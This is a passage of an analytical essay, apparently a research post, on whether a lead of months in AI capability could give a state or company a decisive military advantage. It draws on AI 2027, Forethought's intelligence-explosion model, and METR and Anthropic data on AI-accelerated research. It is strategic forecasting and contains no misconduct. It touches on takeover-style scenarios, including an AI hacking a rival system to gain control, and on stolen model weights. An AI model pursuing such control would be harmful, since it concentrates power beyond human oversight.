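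A follower can fall further behind in time as well as in capability if its AI speeds up research less than the leader's does. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China is two months behind the leading American company in August 2027. AI speeds up China's research tenfold and the company's 25-fold. China also has only half as much computing power as the company, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect China's lag to grow.

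### What survived the retraction

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that such leads are common, but he no longer thinks they tend to last.

Christiano agreed with part of the argument. He wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated. He accepted this for states but not for companies, which makes the concession more relevant to the United States and China than the original dispute was. The concession is still modest, because he didn't say that this outcome was likely, how short the periods would become, or how the loser's nuclear weapons would affect the result.

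States seem better placed than companies to build a large hoard of innovations. A company that refuses to sell its innovations loses income and may fall behind competitors that sell theirs. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2019 that DeepMind's parent company kept funding it even though it had never made a profit, but a government can fund secret research from taxes for much longer. It can also impose publication limits on many companies at once.

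In his review, Kokotajlo guesses that a single corporation would probably have a large enough share of progress if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. To check this roughly with the toy model, suppose the leader finds 30% of its new ideas in secret, the rival finds a third as many secret ideas, and both use the same public research.

- At ten times the industrial-era pace, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the rival 800. The leader needs to be three years ahead, which is 2,400 ideas. Starting from 100, it would take more than 11 years to get there.
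- At 100 times the pace, the leader gains 10,000 ideas a year and the rival 8,000. A lead of 0.3 years is also 2,400 ideas, but the leader now gets there in 14 months.

So the guess looks reasonable at the fast end of Kokotajlo's range and doubtful at the slow end. This calculation holds the leader's share fixed, but the leader would get there sooner if its secret ideas sped up its own research.

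### Does military advantage follow the gap or the calendar?

Kokotajlo assumes that the lead a state needs shrinks in exact proportion to the speed-up. A commenter on his review asked whether gaining a decisive advantage would depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He said it would be a good confirmation if someone found data showing that the years of lead needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but he didn't have such data.

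The commenter's version seems right for combat. If one side's missiles can get through the other's defences, it doesn't matter whether the technological gap took 30 years to open or three. The proportional rule then follows, at least for effective compute, because the gap there depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead. A 24-month lead with a doubling every 12 months gives a fourfold gap, and so does a 2.4-month lead with a doubling every 1.2 months.

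This is why people who expect very rapid AI progress take short leads seriously. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month AI lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwar. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, a commentary on the scenario, acknowledges that three months sounds like a small lead but warns against trusting that intuition when technological change is accelerating.

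A lead may be easier to judge when compared with the length of the transition to superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, makes this comparison for openly available models in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the scenario, these models are one or two years behind the leading companies, and AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in one or two years. When the leaders pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than the best AI of early 2025, so they can't act as a check on superintelligence. The same delay would matter much less if the transition took 20 years.

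Clock time still matters, because the leader has to use its advantage before the rival catches up. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is far enough ahead to hack into a rival system but still needs time to gain full control of it. A short lead is enough only if it produces a large gap and leaves time to exploit it. Faster research helps produce the gap, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the time needed to exploit it.

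*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how much time a fixed capability gap gives the leader. The follower starts six months behind, at the level the leader had reached six months earlier. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, which fades as the gap closes. If both sides halt, the gap stays the same but their chip stocks keep growing. A follower that secretly restarted after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that restarted after two years would need only 5.7 months. The same gap therefore gives the leader about half as much time after two years as it did at the start. The six-month and 12-month figures are assumptions, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, and used to fit the model.

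### Leaks and spying at the old speed

The argument still holds in part if leaks and successful spying don't speed up as much as technology does. In the 2019 essay, Kokotajlo didn't expect them to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because people, institutions and the internet's infrastructure would be much the same as before. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. But they had decades and an entire economy to steal from, whereas an AI project is a smaller target and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

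A commenter on the review made a similar point after the retraction. If the ability to keep secrets stays about the same while research speeds up, a project can accumulate many more secrets before they get out. If a rival steals everything once every six months, a leader that makes 100 discoveries a year will have at most 50 secrets at a time, but one that makes 1,000 will have up to 500. Both leaders are at most about six months ahead in time, but the faster one can have a larger lead in ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor. He wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads, but thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration.

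Gan's model contains a version of this assumption. Each month 10.6% of the remaining capability gap leaks to the follower, and that percentage doesn't rise as computing power grows. This is one reason why catch-up time falls only by about half over two years in which computing power grows 16-fold. (The other is diminishing returns, since quadrupling the chips only doubles the research speed.)

In the model, secrecy could also lengthen a lead. Suppose a follower six months behind gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader cut off all diffusion and the follower's own research continued at the same speed, the follower would need 30 months to close the gap. No real leader could stop diffusion completely, but even partial success might lengthen its lead more than moderately faster research would.

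Commenters on the review also questioned whether all ideas are equally valuable. If the easy discoveries in each field come first, a state that turns to a neglected field may advance quickly at first and then slow down. One commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. A state could trail in total ideas and still have the one that lets it find submarines, so counting ideas, like counting months, gives only a rough measure of what each side can do.

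### Factories, training and diplomacy

Even if AI research becomes 100 times as fast, other kinds of work may not speed up as much. Suppose a state still needs three years to re-equip its forces after a breakthrough. A 30-year lead is long enough to re-equip them ten times over before its rival starts, while a 0.3-year lead is long enough to re-equip only a tenth of them. The proportional rule treats these leads as equivalent, even though the shorter one leaves most of the state's forces with their old equipment when its rival starts.

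According to Alexander, the AI 2027 team's favourite example of rapid industrial change is the bomber factory that Ford built at Willow Run during the Second World War. Three years after the US government asked for it, the factory was producing a bomber every hour. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could manage a comparable conversion in one year. Alexander is sceptical, but even that would be a threefold speed-up, far short of 10- or 100-fold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that robotics has progressed slowly compared with the rest of AI, which is another reason to doubt that factories will keep pace with software.

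Research on physical weapons may not keep pace either, because it requires experiments. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform physical technology almost overnight, whether the remaining problems are easy or hard. If they are easy, even random trial and error solves them quickly, so greater intelligence adds little speed (in one modelled scenario, the work goes only 1.8 times as fast). If there are many possible answers and misleading results, intelligence helps far more, but someone still has to run the tests. A state might therefore be decades ahead in software, measured by ordinary rates of progress, but only a few years ahead in missiles.

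A short lead is most likely to be enough in cyber operations, because copying software costs almost nothing. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review thought that a strategic threat must eventually involve more than software. That is probably true of occupying a country, but less clearly true of crippling its defences.

Slow construction can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. An adversary whose research speeds up sharply may find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner can modify them. The leader might then need only a few new weapons, because the defender couldn't change its force in time.

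Training, command and diplomacy depend on people. In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said social change won't keep up with AI systems that think 100 times as fast as humans, because humans will still think at normal speed. He expects AI assistants to help them, so the pace of social change would fall somewhere between the two. The same is probably true of soldiers learning new tactics and commanders learning when to trust new systems.

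Slow institutions might benefit either side. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that governments would have to respond far faster than their institutions allow, with little time to deliberate at length or learn by trial and error. Rivals might fail to form an alliance before the leader became too strong, but the leader's own government might still be debating what to do when its lead ran out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that rapid AI progress could also push governments into hasty decisions. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a coalition to share AI research would be hard to form, because progress depended on rare, talented people talking face to face. That obstacle shrinks as AI takes over the research, since allies can pool chips and models more easily than they can pool people.

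### What has to speed up

The range of 0.3 to 3 years comes from dividing 30 years by an assumed speed-up, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China three to six months behind the United States. By Kokotajlo's rule, a lead that short matches 30 years of industrial-era progress only if technology moves 60 to 120 times as fast as it did then. The technologies that decide the war would also have to speed up that much. AI research could do so while missile design and shipbuilding sped up far less.

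The argument shows that a lead of months can't be dismissed just because past leads of months achieved little. Whether such a lead would be enough depends on three things that can't be inferred from the argument: how much faster research becomes, how much of it the leader can keep to itself, and how long the leader needs to turn the results into something usable in war.

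## How much could automated AI research widen a lead?

No company has yet handed all its AI research to AI, so estimates of how fast such research would go come from models and scenarios. The most explicit model is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It covers one developer, with no rivals or wars, but its estimates of the speed of progress are what we need to calculate how far apart two rivals would be.

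### A model of software that improves itself

The model starts when a company has AI that can do all the work of its AI researchers. Forethought assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, all as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour going into AI research by 900. Forethought also assumes that the company gets no more chips after that point, so progress comes only from better software, meaning algorithms, training data and anything else that gets more out of the same hardware.

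Three equations describe what happens next:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^(*λ*) × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*R* = (*bL*)^(*α*) × (*cC*)^(1 − *α*)

*L* = *dS*

*S* is the level of software, and the first equation gives how fast it improves. *R* is research effort, which combines labour (*L*) with computing power for experiments (*C*). The third equation creates the feedback by making labour proportional to software, because better software means more and better AI researchers. The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* only set the starting speed.

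The result depends mostly on the exponents. Forethought's central value for *λ* is 0.6, which is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. An *α* of 0.5 gives labour and experiments equal weight. A *β* of 0.25 makes improvements harder to find as software gets better.

Better software therefore supplies more labour, but each further improvement needs more labour than the last. Combining the equations shows which effect wins:

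time for the next doubling of software = time for the last doubling × 2^(*β* − *λα*)

Forethought uses *r* for the ratio *λα*/*β*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the last only if *r* is above 1.

With the central values, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, so the pace of progress would double only after software had doubled 20 times. If *r* were 2.4, each doubling would take 11% less time, and after 20 of them progress would be 11 times as fast. If *r* were 0.6, each doubling would take 15% longer and the initial burst of progress would fade.

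If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the level of software in the equations would reach infinity in a finite time. To prevent this, Forethought adds a ceiling and lowers *r* by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the central case, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so progress speeds up until that point and slows down afterward.

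### Where the numbers come from

Having 900 times as much labour would not make research 900 times as fast, because experiments still need chips and time. Forethought collected several estimates of the initial speed-up:

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for an overall figure | 10 times |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
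| Researchers' guesses about working with a tenth of the computing power | 21 times |
| The model's own equations | 15 times |
| AI 2027 team, for AI that matches the best human coders but has weaker research judgement | 5 times |
| AI 2027 team, for AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 times |

Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than all but one of these. It is cautious because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

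The value of *r* starts from data and then goes through a series of adjustments, most of them based on judgement:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's measurements of progress in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add: better software also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add: improvements made after a model's initial training | 4 |
| Subtract: computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
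| Subtract: no larger hardware on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Subtract: returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments is larger than the 0.2 gap between the final figure and the threshold of 1. Forethought therefore gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and estimates only about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

The distance to the limits of software is even more uncertain. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 arithmetical operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning, so AI should have room to become about 10,000 times as efficient at learning before it matches people. Forethought's range for this gap is two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Human learning is also short of the limit, because a brain sees very little data for its size, spends much of its time on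 things irrelevant to AI research, and cannot share what it has learned by copying it. Forethought guesses that these and other constraints leave room for another four to ten orders of magnitude of improvement.

The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently risen about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. It would also far exceed any gain on record, since the largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI reports is about a hundredfold over three years.

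### What the model predicts

Forethought ran many simulations with inputs drawn at random from these ranges, and counted how often a given amount of AI progress happened within a short time.

| AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| Ten years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

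A "year of progress" here includes the contribution of new chips, which Forethought takes to be half of the total. The simulated company gets no new chips, so it needs six years' worth of software progress to make three years of overall progress. An eightfold speed-up in software is therefore about a fourfold speed-up overall, and the median company can make three years of overall progress in one year as long as it doesn't slow down much. This is why the first row has better-than-even odds.

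AI can advance a long way in three years. It took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, which could reason through hard problems in mathematics and programming.

Changes to the model make a moderate difference. If the company has to spend some of its gains on shortening training runs, the results hardly change. If AI speeds up research gradually in the years before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though partly because Forethought uses more optimistic inputs in that version. Thirty years of progress in one year would require 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a new kind of AI that doesn't depend on effective compute in the same way.

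The simulations leave out any pause for people to understand what their systems are doing or check that they are safe. They hold chips fixed, which probably leads them to underestimate progress. Forethought calls the simulations a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against taking the numbers literally. The broad finding that a threefold speed-up seems likely and a tenfold one possible may be the most useful for estimating a military lead.

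### Two rivals six months apart

The effect on a lead is easy to calculate if the follower goes through the same acceleration as the leader, but later. The table gives the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's, with growth starting at the recent rate of ten times a year.

| Clock-time lead | Recent pace | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
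| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 6 | 320 |
| 6 months | 3 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 9 months | 6 | 180 | 32 million |

At ten years in one, moving from a three-month lead to a six-month lead multiplies the gap by more than 300.

But the gap doesn't last. Suppose the leader makes ten years of progress in one year at an even pace and then reaches the limits of software. The follower does the same six months later.

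| Months since the leader's acceleration began | Leader's effective compute relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 560 |
| 6 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 100,000 |
| 15 | 320 |
| 18 | 1 |

The gap stays above a thousandfold for about 11 months and at its peak for only six months. A shorter lead would give a smaller peak. A faster explosion, in which the leader finished before the follower started, would widen the gap to the full ten orders of magnitude, but only until the follower started and caught up. The leader is never more than six months ahead in calendar time while the leader is still improving.

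Once both sides reach the limits, they differ only in how many chips they have. A state with five times as many chips could still run five times as many copies of the same AI, so it might keep an advantage in quantity even after its rival's AI becomes as good as its own.

Forethought's paper includes an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for a gap somewhat larger than 100,000 times. A millionfold increase in effective compute might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, thinking four times as fast and each much more capable. A workforce of 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts would become 30 million at a level well above them. That is a huge advantage in research, but the military advantage depends on how much of the research the leader can turn into weapons or operations in 11 months.

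The example's least realistic assumption is that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. With fewer chips, the follower would improve more slowly at every stage. In Forethought's equations, with the central values, speed is proportional to *C*^0.3, where *C* is computing power for experiments. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore take about twice as long, or 24 months where the leader took 12. Because it also started six months late, the leader's clock-time lead would grow from six months to 18.

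This probably understates the handicap, because chips also run the AI researchers. If a tenth of the chips also means a tenth of the researchers, speed becomes proportional to *C*^0.6, the follower takes four times as long, and the lead grows to 42 months. With half the leader's chips, the follower would take about 18 months instead of 12, and the lead would double to a year.

So a leader with many more chips could lengthen its lead in time as well as in capability. But the calculation assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy or steal the leader's software at month six, much of the advantage disappears. RAND analysts have put estimates like these into economic models of competing states.

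### Aschenbrenner's months

Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for faster progress in *Situational Awareness*. He imagines a company running the equivalent of many millions of automated AI researchers, each working much faster than a person. He suggests they could make a decade of algorithmic progress, or five or more orders of magnitude, in a year or less.

This is less extreme compared with Forethought's figures than it sounds, because he counts only algorithms. Forethought counts a decade of software progress as about five years of overall progress. That falls between the outcome Forethought considers about 60% likely and the one it considers about 20% likely.

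At five orders of magnitude a year, a six-month lead is a gap of about 300 times, and a two-month lead is a gap of about seven times. His view that months could be decisive is therefore plausible as a claim about capability if the lead is around six months, but much weaker if it is one or two. It also depends on superintelligence producing military results almost at once, before the follower goes through the same intelligence explosion.

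Aschenbrenner also wants a longer lead for safety reasons. A state only a couple of months ahead would not have time to stop and make sure that its AI was safe, whereas one that was a year or two ahead could use some of that time to do so. Such a pause would make the usable lead shorter than the measured one. A state that is six months ahead and pauses for four months has two months left to exploit its advantage.

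### The race in AI 2027

*AI 2027* applies the same ideas to particular companies and dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a leading American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. These gaps are assumptions, but the story depends heavily on them. In the scenario, AI goes from matching the best human coders in March 2027 to superintelligence around the end of the year. A competitor nine months behind would match the best human coders at about the time OpenBrain reached superintelligence.

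The scenario uses a "research multiplier", which is how many times faster a company makes algorithmic progress with AI than it would with human researchers alone. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and in 2027 it rises to 4 in March, 25 in August and 50 in September. At 50, the company makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China's AI effort is about six months behind OpenBrain in 2026 and is short of chips. In February 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and China's researchers start using it in their own work. Partly because of the theft, China is within two months of OpenBrain by August, even though AI speeds up its research only 10-fold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain.

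"Two months behind" is ambiguous when the two sides move at different speeds. It could mean that China has reached the point where OpenBrain stood two months earlier. If OpenBrain worked at its August speed during those months, it did what used to be 50 months' work on algorithms, which would take China five months at ten times the ordinary pace. The theft shortened the lead, but OpenBrain's faster research could lengthen it again unless China stole the next model too.

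Forethought places the scenario towards the fast end of its range and gives roughly a 20% chance that a real intelligence explosion would be faster than the AI 2027 team's median. The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt the forecasting model behind the scenario, and the new model gives later dates, mainly because of smaller expected gains from partly automated research. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, produced a simplified version with eight parameters. This version, described in METR's *Notes*, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

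Later dates for an intelligence explosion could change who is ahead when it starts, because five years is long enough for a follower to build chip factories or for a leader to lose its advantage. Later dates do not by themselves make the explosion slower or the gap between rivals smaller.

### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The most common objection is that AI can supply any amount of labour but not the computing power that experiments need. New ideas for training models have to be tested, and large experiments occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are sceptical of explosive software progress for this kind of reason. They doubt that it would continue beyond one order of magnitude of improvement in algorithms, whereas Forethought expects at least several.

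Much of the disagreement comes down to a number that Forethought fixes at 1, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. It measures how easily one can replace the other. At 1, more labour always helps, however few chips there are. Below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling. To see how much this matters, take a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight, and multiply labour by 900:

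| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Highest increase that any amount of labour could bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the explosion hardly happens. Nobody has measured it under conditions like these, because no company has ever had 900 times as much labour with the same chips.

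Automated researchers could get more out of limited computing power by running smaller experiments, choosing them better, catching bugs before they waste a training run and stopping early when an idea is failing. Aschenbrenner thinks they could use their chips about ten times as effectively as people do. The AI 2027 team asked human AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, and they expected to work about 40% more slowly. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the slowdown would be 90%. However, these were guesses about ordinary human teams, and a limit that barely affects people could still hold back an automated workforce hundreds of times larger.

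Even with plenty of experiments, diminishing returns may also slow progress, because later improvements can take much more effort. Forethought's *r* includes this effect, and in roughly 40% of its cases progress slows from the start. The initial speed-up can still be large enough to bring several years of progress before the slowdown matters.

How far the explosion runs limits the gap it can open between two rivals. If Erdil and Barnett are right that it ends after one order of magnitude, a leader cannot gain more than a tenfold advantage in algorithms from it, whether its rival is six months or six years behind, because the rival eventually reaches the same level. A hundred-thousandfold gap requires an explosion that runs for at least five orders of magnitude.

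### Evidence from inside Anthropic

By 2026, analysts no longer had to rely only on forecasts. Public benchmarks can show that AI has become good at research tasks, but as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, they can't show how much it speeds up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires data from inside the companies.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index rates work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and fully autonomous in none of it.

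Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Anthropic was therefore using Claude to grade Claude, but ordinary rating errors seem unlikely to explain such a large change since February.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose every task took the same time and the 26% that Claude led became instantaneous. If nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. But AI could also speed up a task many times over without leading it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the same 26%, but there is no matching figure for competitors. Without one, a rise from 1% to 26% at one company doesn't show that it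 is pulling ahead of its competitors, because they may be automating just as quickly.

METR tried to measure how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes probably contributed more to its start in late 2025.

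Doubling the pace of progress takes more than doubling the work of each researcher. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Software is only one source of progress, alongside computing power for training. If software alone is responsible for the change, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for progress as a whole to double. Allowing for doubt about how much is due to AI, she uses 2 to 3.
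2. Labour is only one input to software, alongside experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping it going takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, although people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. Even before full automation, a threefold rise in the pace of software progress would fall within Forethought's range for the initial jump. If the acceleration keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

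Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers get much more done has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once he includes that extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's assessment had ruled out a different explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for *training*.

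Tadepalli's objection leaves the possible speed-up just as large but limits it to developers with enough chips. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times the labour alone gives about 3.5 times the progress, and the full tenfold gain also requires ten times the chips. A rival that stole the leader's best model would gain the labour but not the chips needed for the full speed-up.

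In twelve months AI has therefore probably sped up its own development noticeably, which is close to what sceptics thought it might never do. The effect on a lead is still modest. If the pace of progress has doubled, from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, a six-month lead now means a tenfold gap in effective compute instead of a threefold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

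### OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration

Before a language model learns to answer questions or write programs, it learns to predict text. Its "pretraining loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

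This is strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but automated research is only one possible explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. The long flat stretch before the break also fits this explanation, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older.

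The loss also leaves out everything a model learns afterwards. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding and scientific problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Such indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this mismatch, METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A loss that falls seven times as fast therefore does not mean that capabilities, let alone military ones, grow seven times as fast.

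These data also can't show how far OpenAI is ahead of or behind a competitor. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, but a model's loss depends on the test text and on how the model breaks text into pieces, so subtracting one company's loss from another's would be meaningless.

### Did either company pull away?

The best evidence on that comes from comparing companies on the same benchmarks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer tracks each company's best score over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, but Anthropic's didn't. OpenAI overtook the others and stayed in front for a while. Then, in late 2025, Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, and it caught up.

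On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same improvement in training arriving a year or so late, with AI-assisted research playing a smaller part than METR thinks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this explanation. It found that three of the four measures it examined showed clear acceleration and that reasoning models were the cause. But METR had seen internal evidence from 2026 that outsiders haven't seen, and its 80% estimate was for the current acceleration, not for how it began.

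Whatever caused the two accelerations, the pattern looks like a small-scale version of the two-rival example. One company sped up and the gap widened, then the other sped up and the gap closed. However, both companies are American, and neither was close to full automation in 2024 or 2025. If AI does more of the research, the company that speeds up first might gain so much in a year that the other never gets the chance to speed up too.

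Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the company's loss data gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. These are the early signs one would expect if companies were "going quiet", as Kokotajlo predicted in 2019. A company that automates its research can keep its findings secret more easily, because automated researchers don't change employers and take what they know with them.

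## How long does it take to turn better AI into better forces?

Better AI has no military effect until armed forces can use it in weapons, plans or operations. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, called an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to absorb AI. If so, even the enormous gaps in AI capability that might open during an intelligence explosion would matter little, since they would close before the leader could put its better AI to military use. But a follower that caught up in AI would also need time to absorb it, so its forces could still lag behind the leader's.

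### When the delay cancels out

Suppose the follower gets a given model *L* months after the leader. The leader needs *C* months to turn that model into usable forces, and the follower needs *F* months. The leader's forces are ready in month *C* and the follower's in month *L* + *F*, so

lead in forces = *L* + *F* − *C*

With a six-month lead in models, this gives:

| Leader's conversion time | Follower's conversion time | Lead in forces |
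|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 30 months | None |
| 36 months | 24 months | Follower is 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | 36 months | 18 months |

If both sides take equally long to turn better AI into better forces, the delay doesn't shrink the lead. The lead disappears only if the follower converts faster. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official whom The Cipher Brief interviewed, thinks a three-month gap can vanish quickly if the other side is better at putting AI to use.

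The longer conversion takes, the easier it is for the follower to catch up by converting faster. If the leader needs 36 months, a follower that takes 17% less time cancels a six-month lead. If the leader needs 12 months, the follower has to be twice as fast, and if the leader needs only six, the follower would have to convert instantly. A short lead in models therefore matters most where conversion is quick.

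For many uses, the follower may already have a good enough model. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) argues that armed forces need a model they understand and can deploy more than they need the most advanced one. If both sides' models can already guide a drone to a tank, *L* is zero for that purpose and only the conversion times matter.

The first side to field a weapon may also have few of them at first. Suppose the leader builds 1,000 drones a month and the follower starts six months later at the same rate. In month 6, the leader has 6,000 drones and the follower has none. By month 24, the leader has 24,000 to the follower's 18,000, so its relative advantage has shrunk as its force has grown. If the follower instead builds 2,000 a month, it catches up in month 12.

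### Where the years go

Turning better AI into better forces means designing a system, testing it, producing it, training people to use it, writing doctrine (the rules for how units fight with it) and making it work with the rest of the force. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the most expensive American weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster pathway that is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

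Individual cases vary widely around the average. Most of the examples below come from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment by a former Army aviation officer.

| System | Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract to fielding | 16 years | Steckler |
| Army augmented-reality headset | Three attempts, nothing yet usable in operations | 8 years | GAO |
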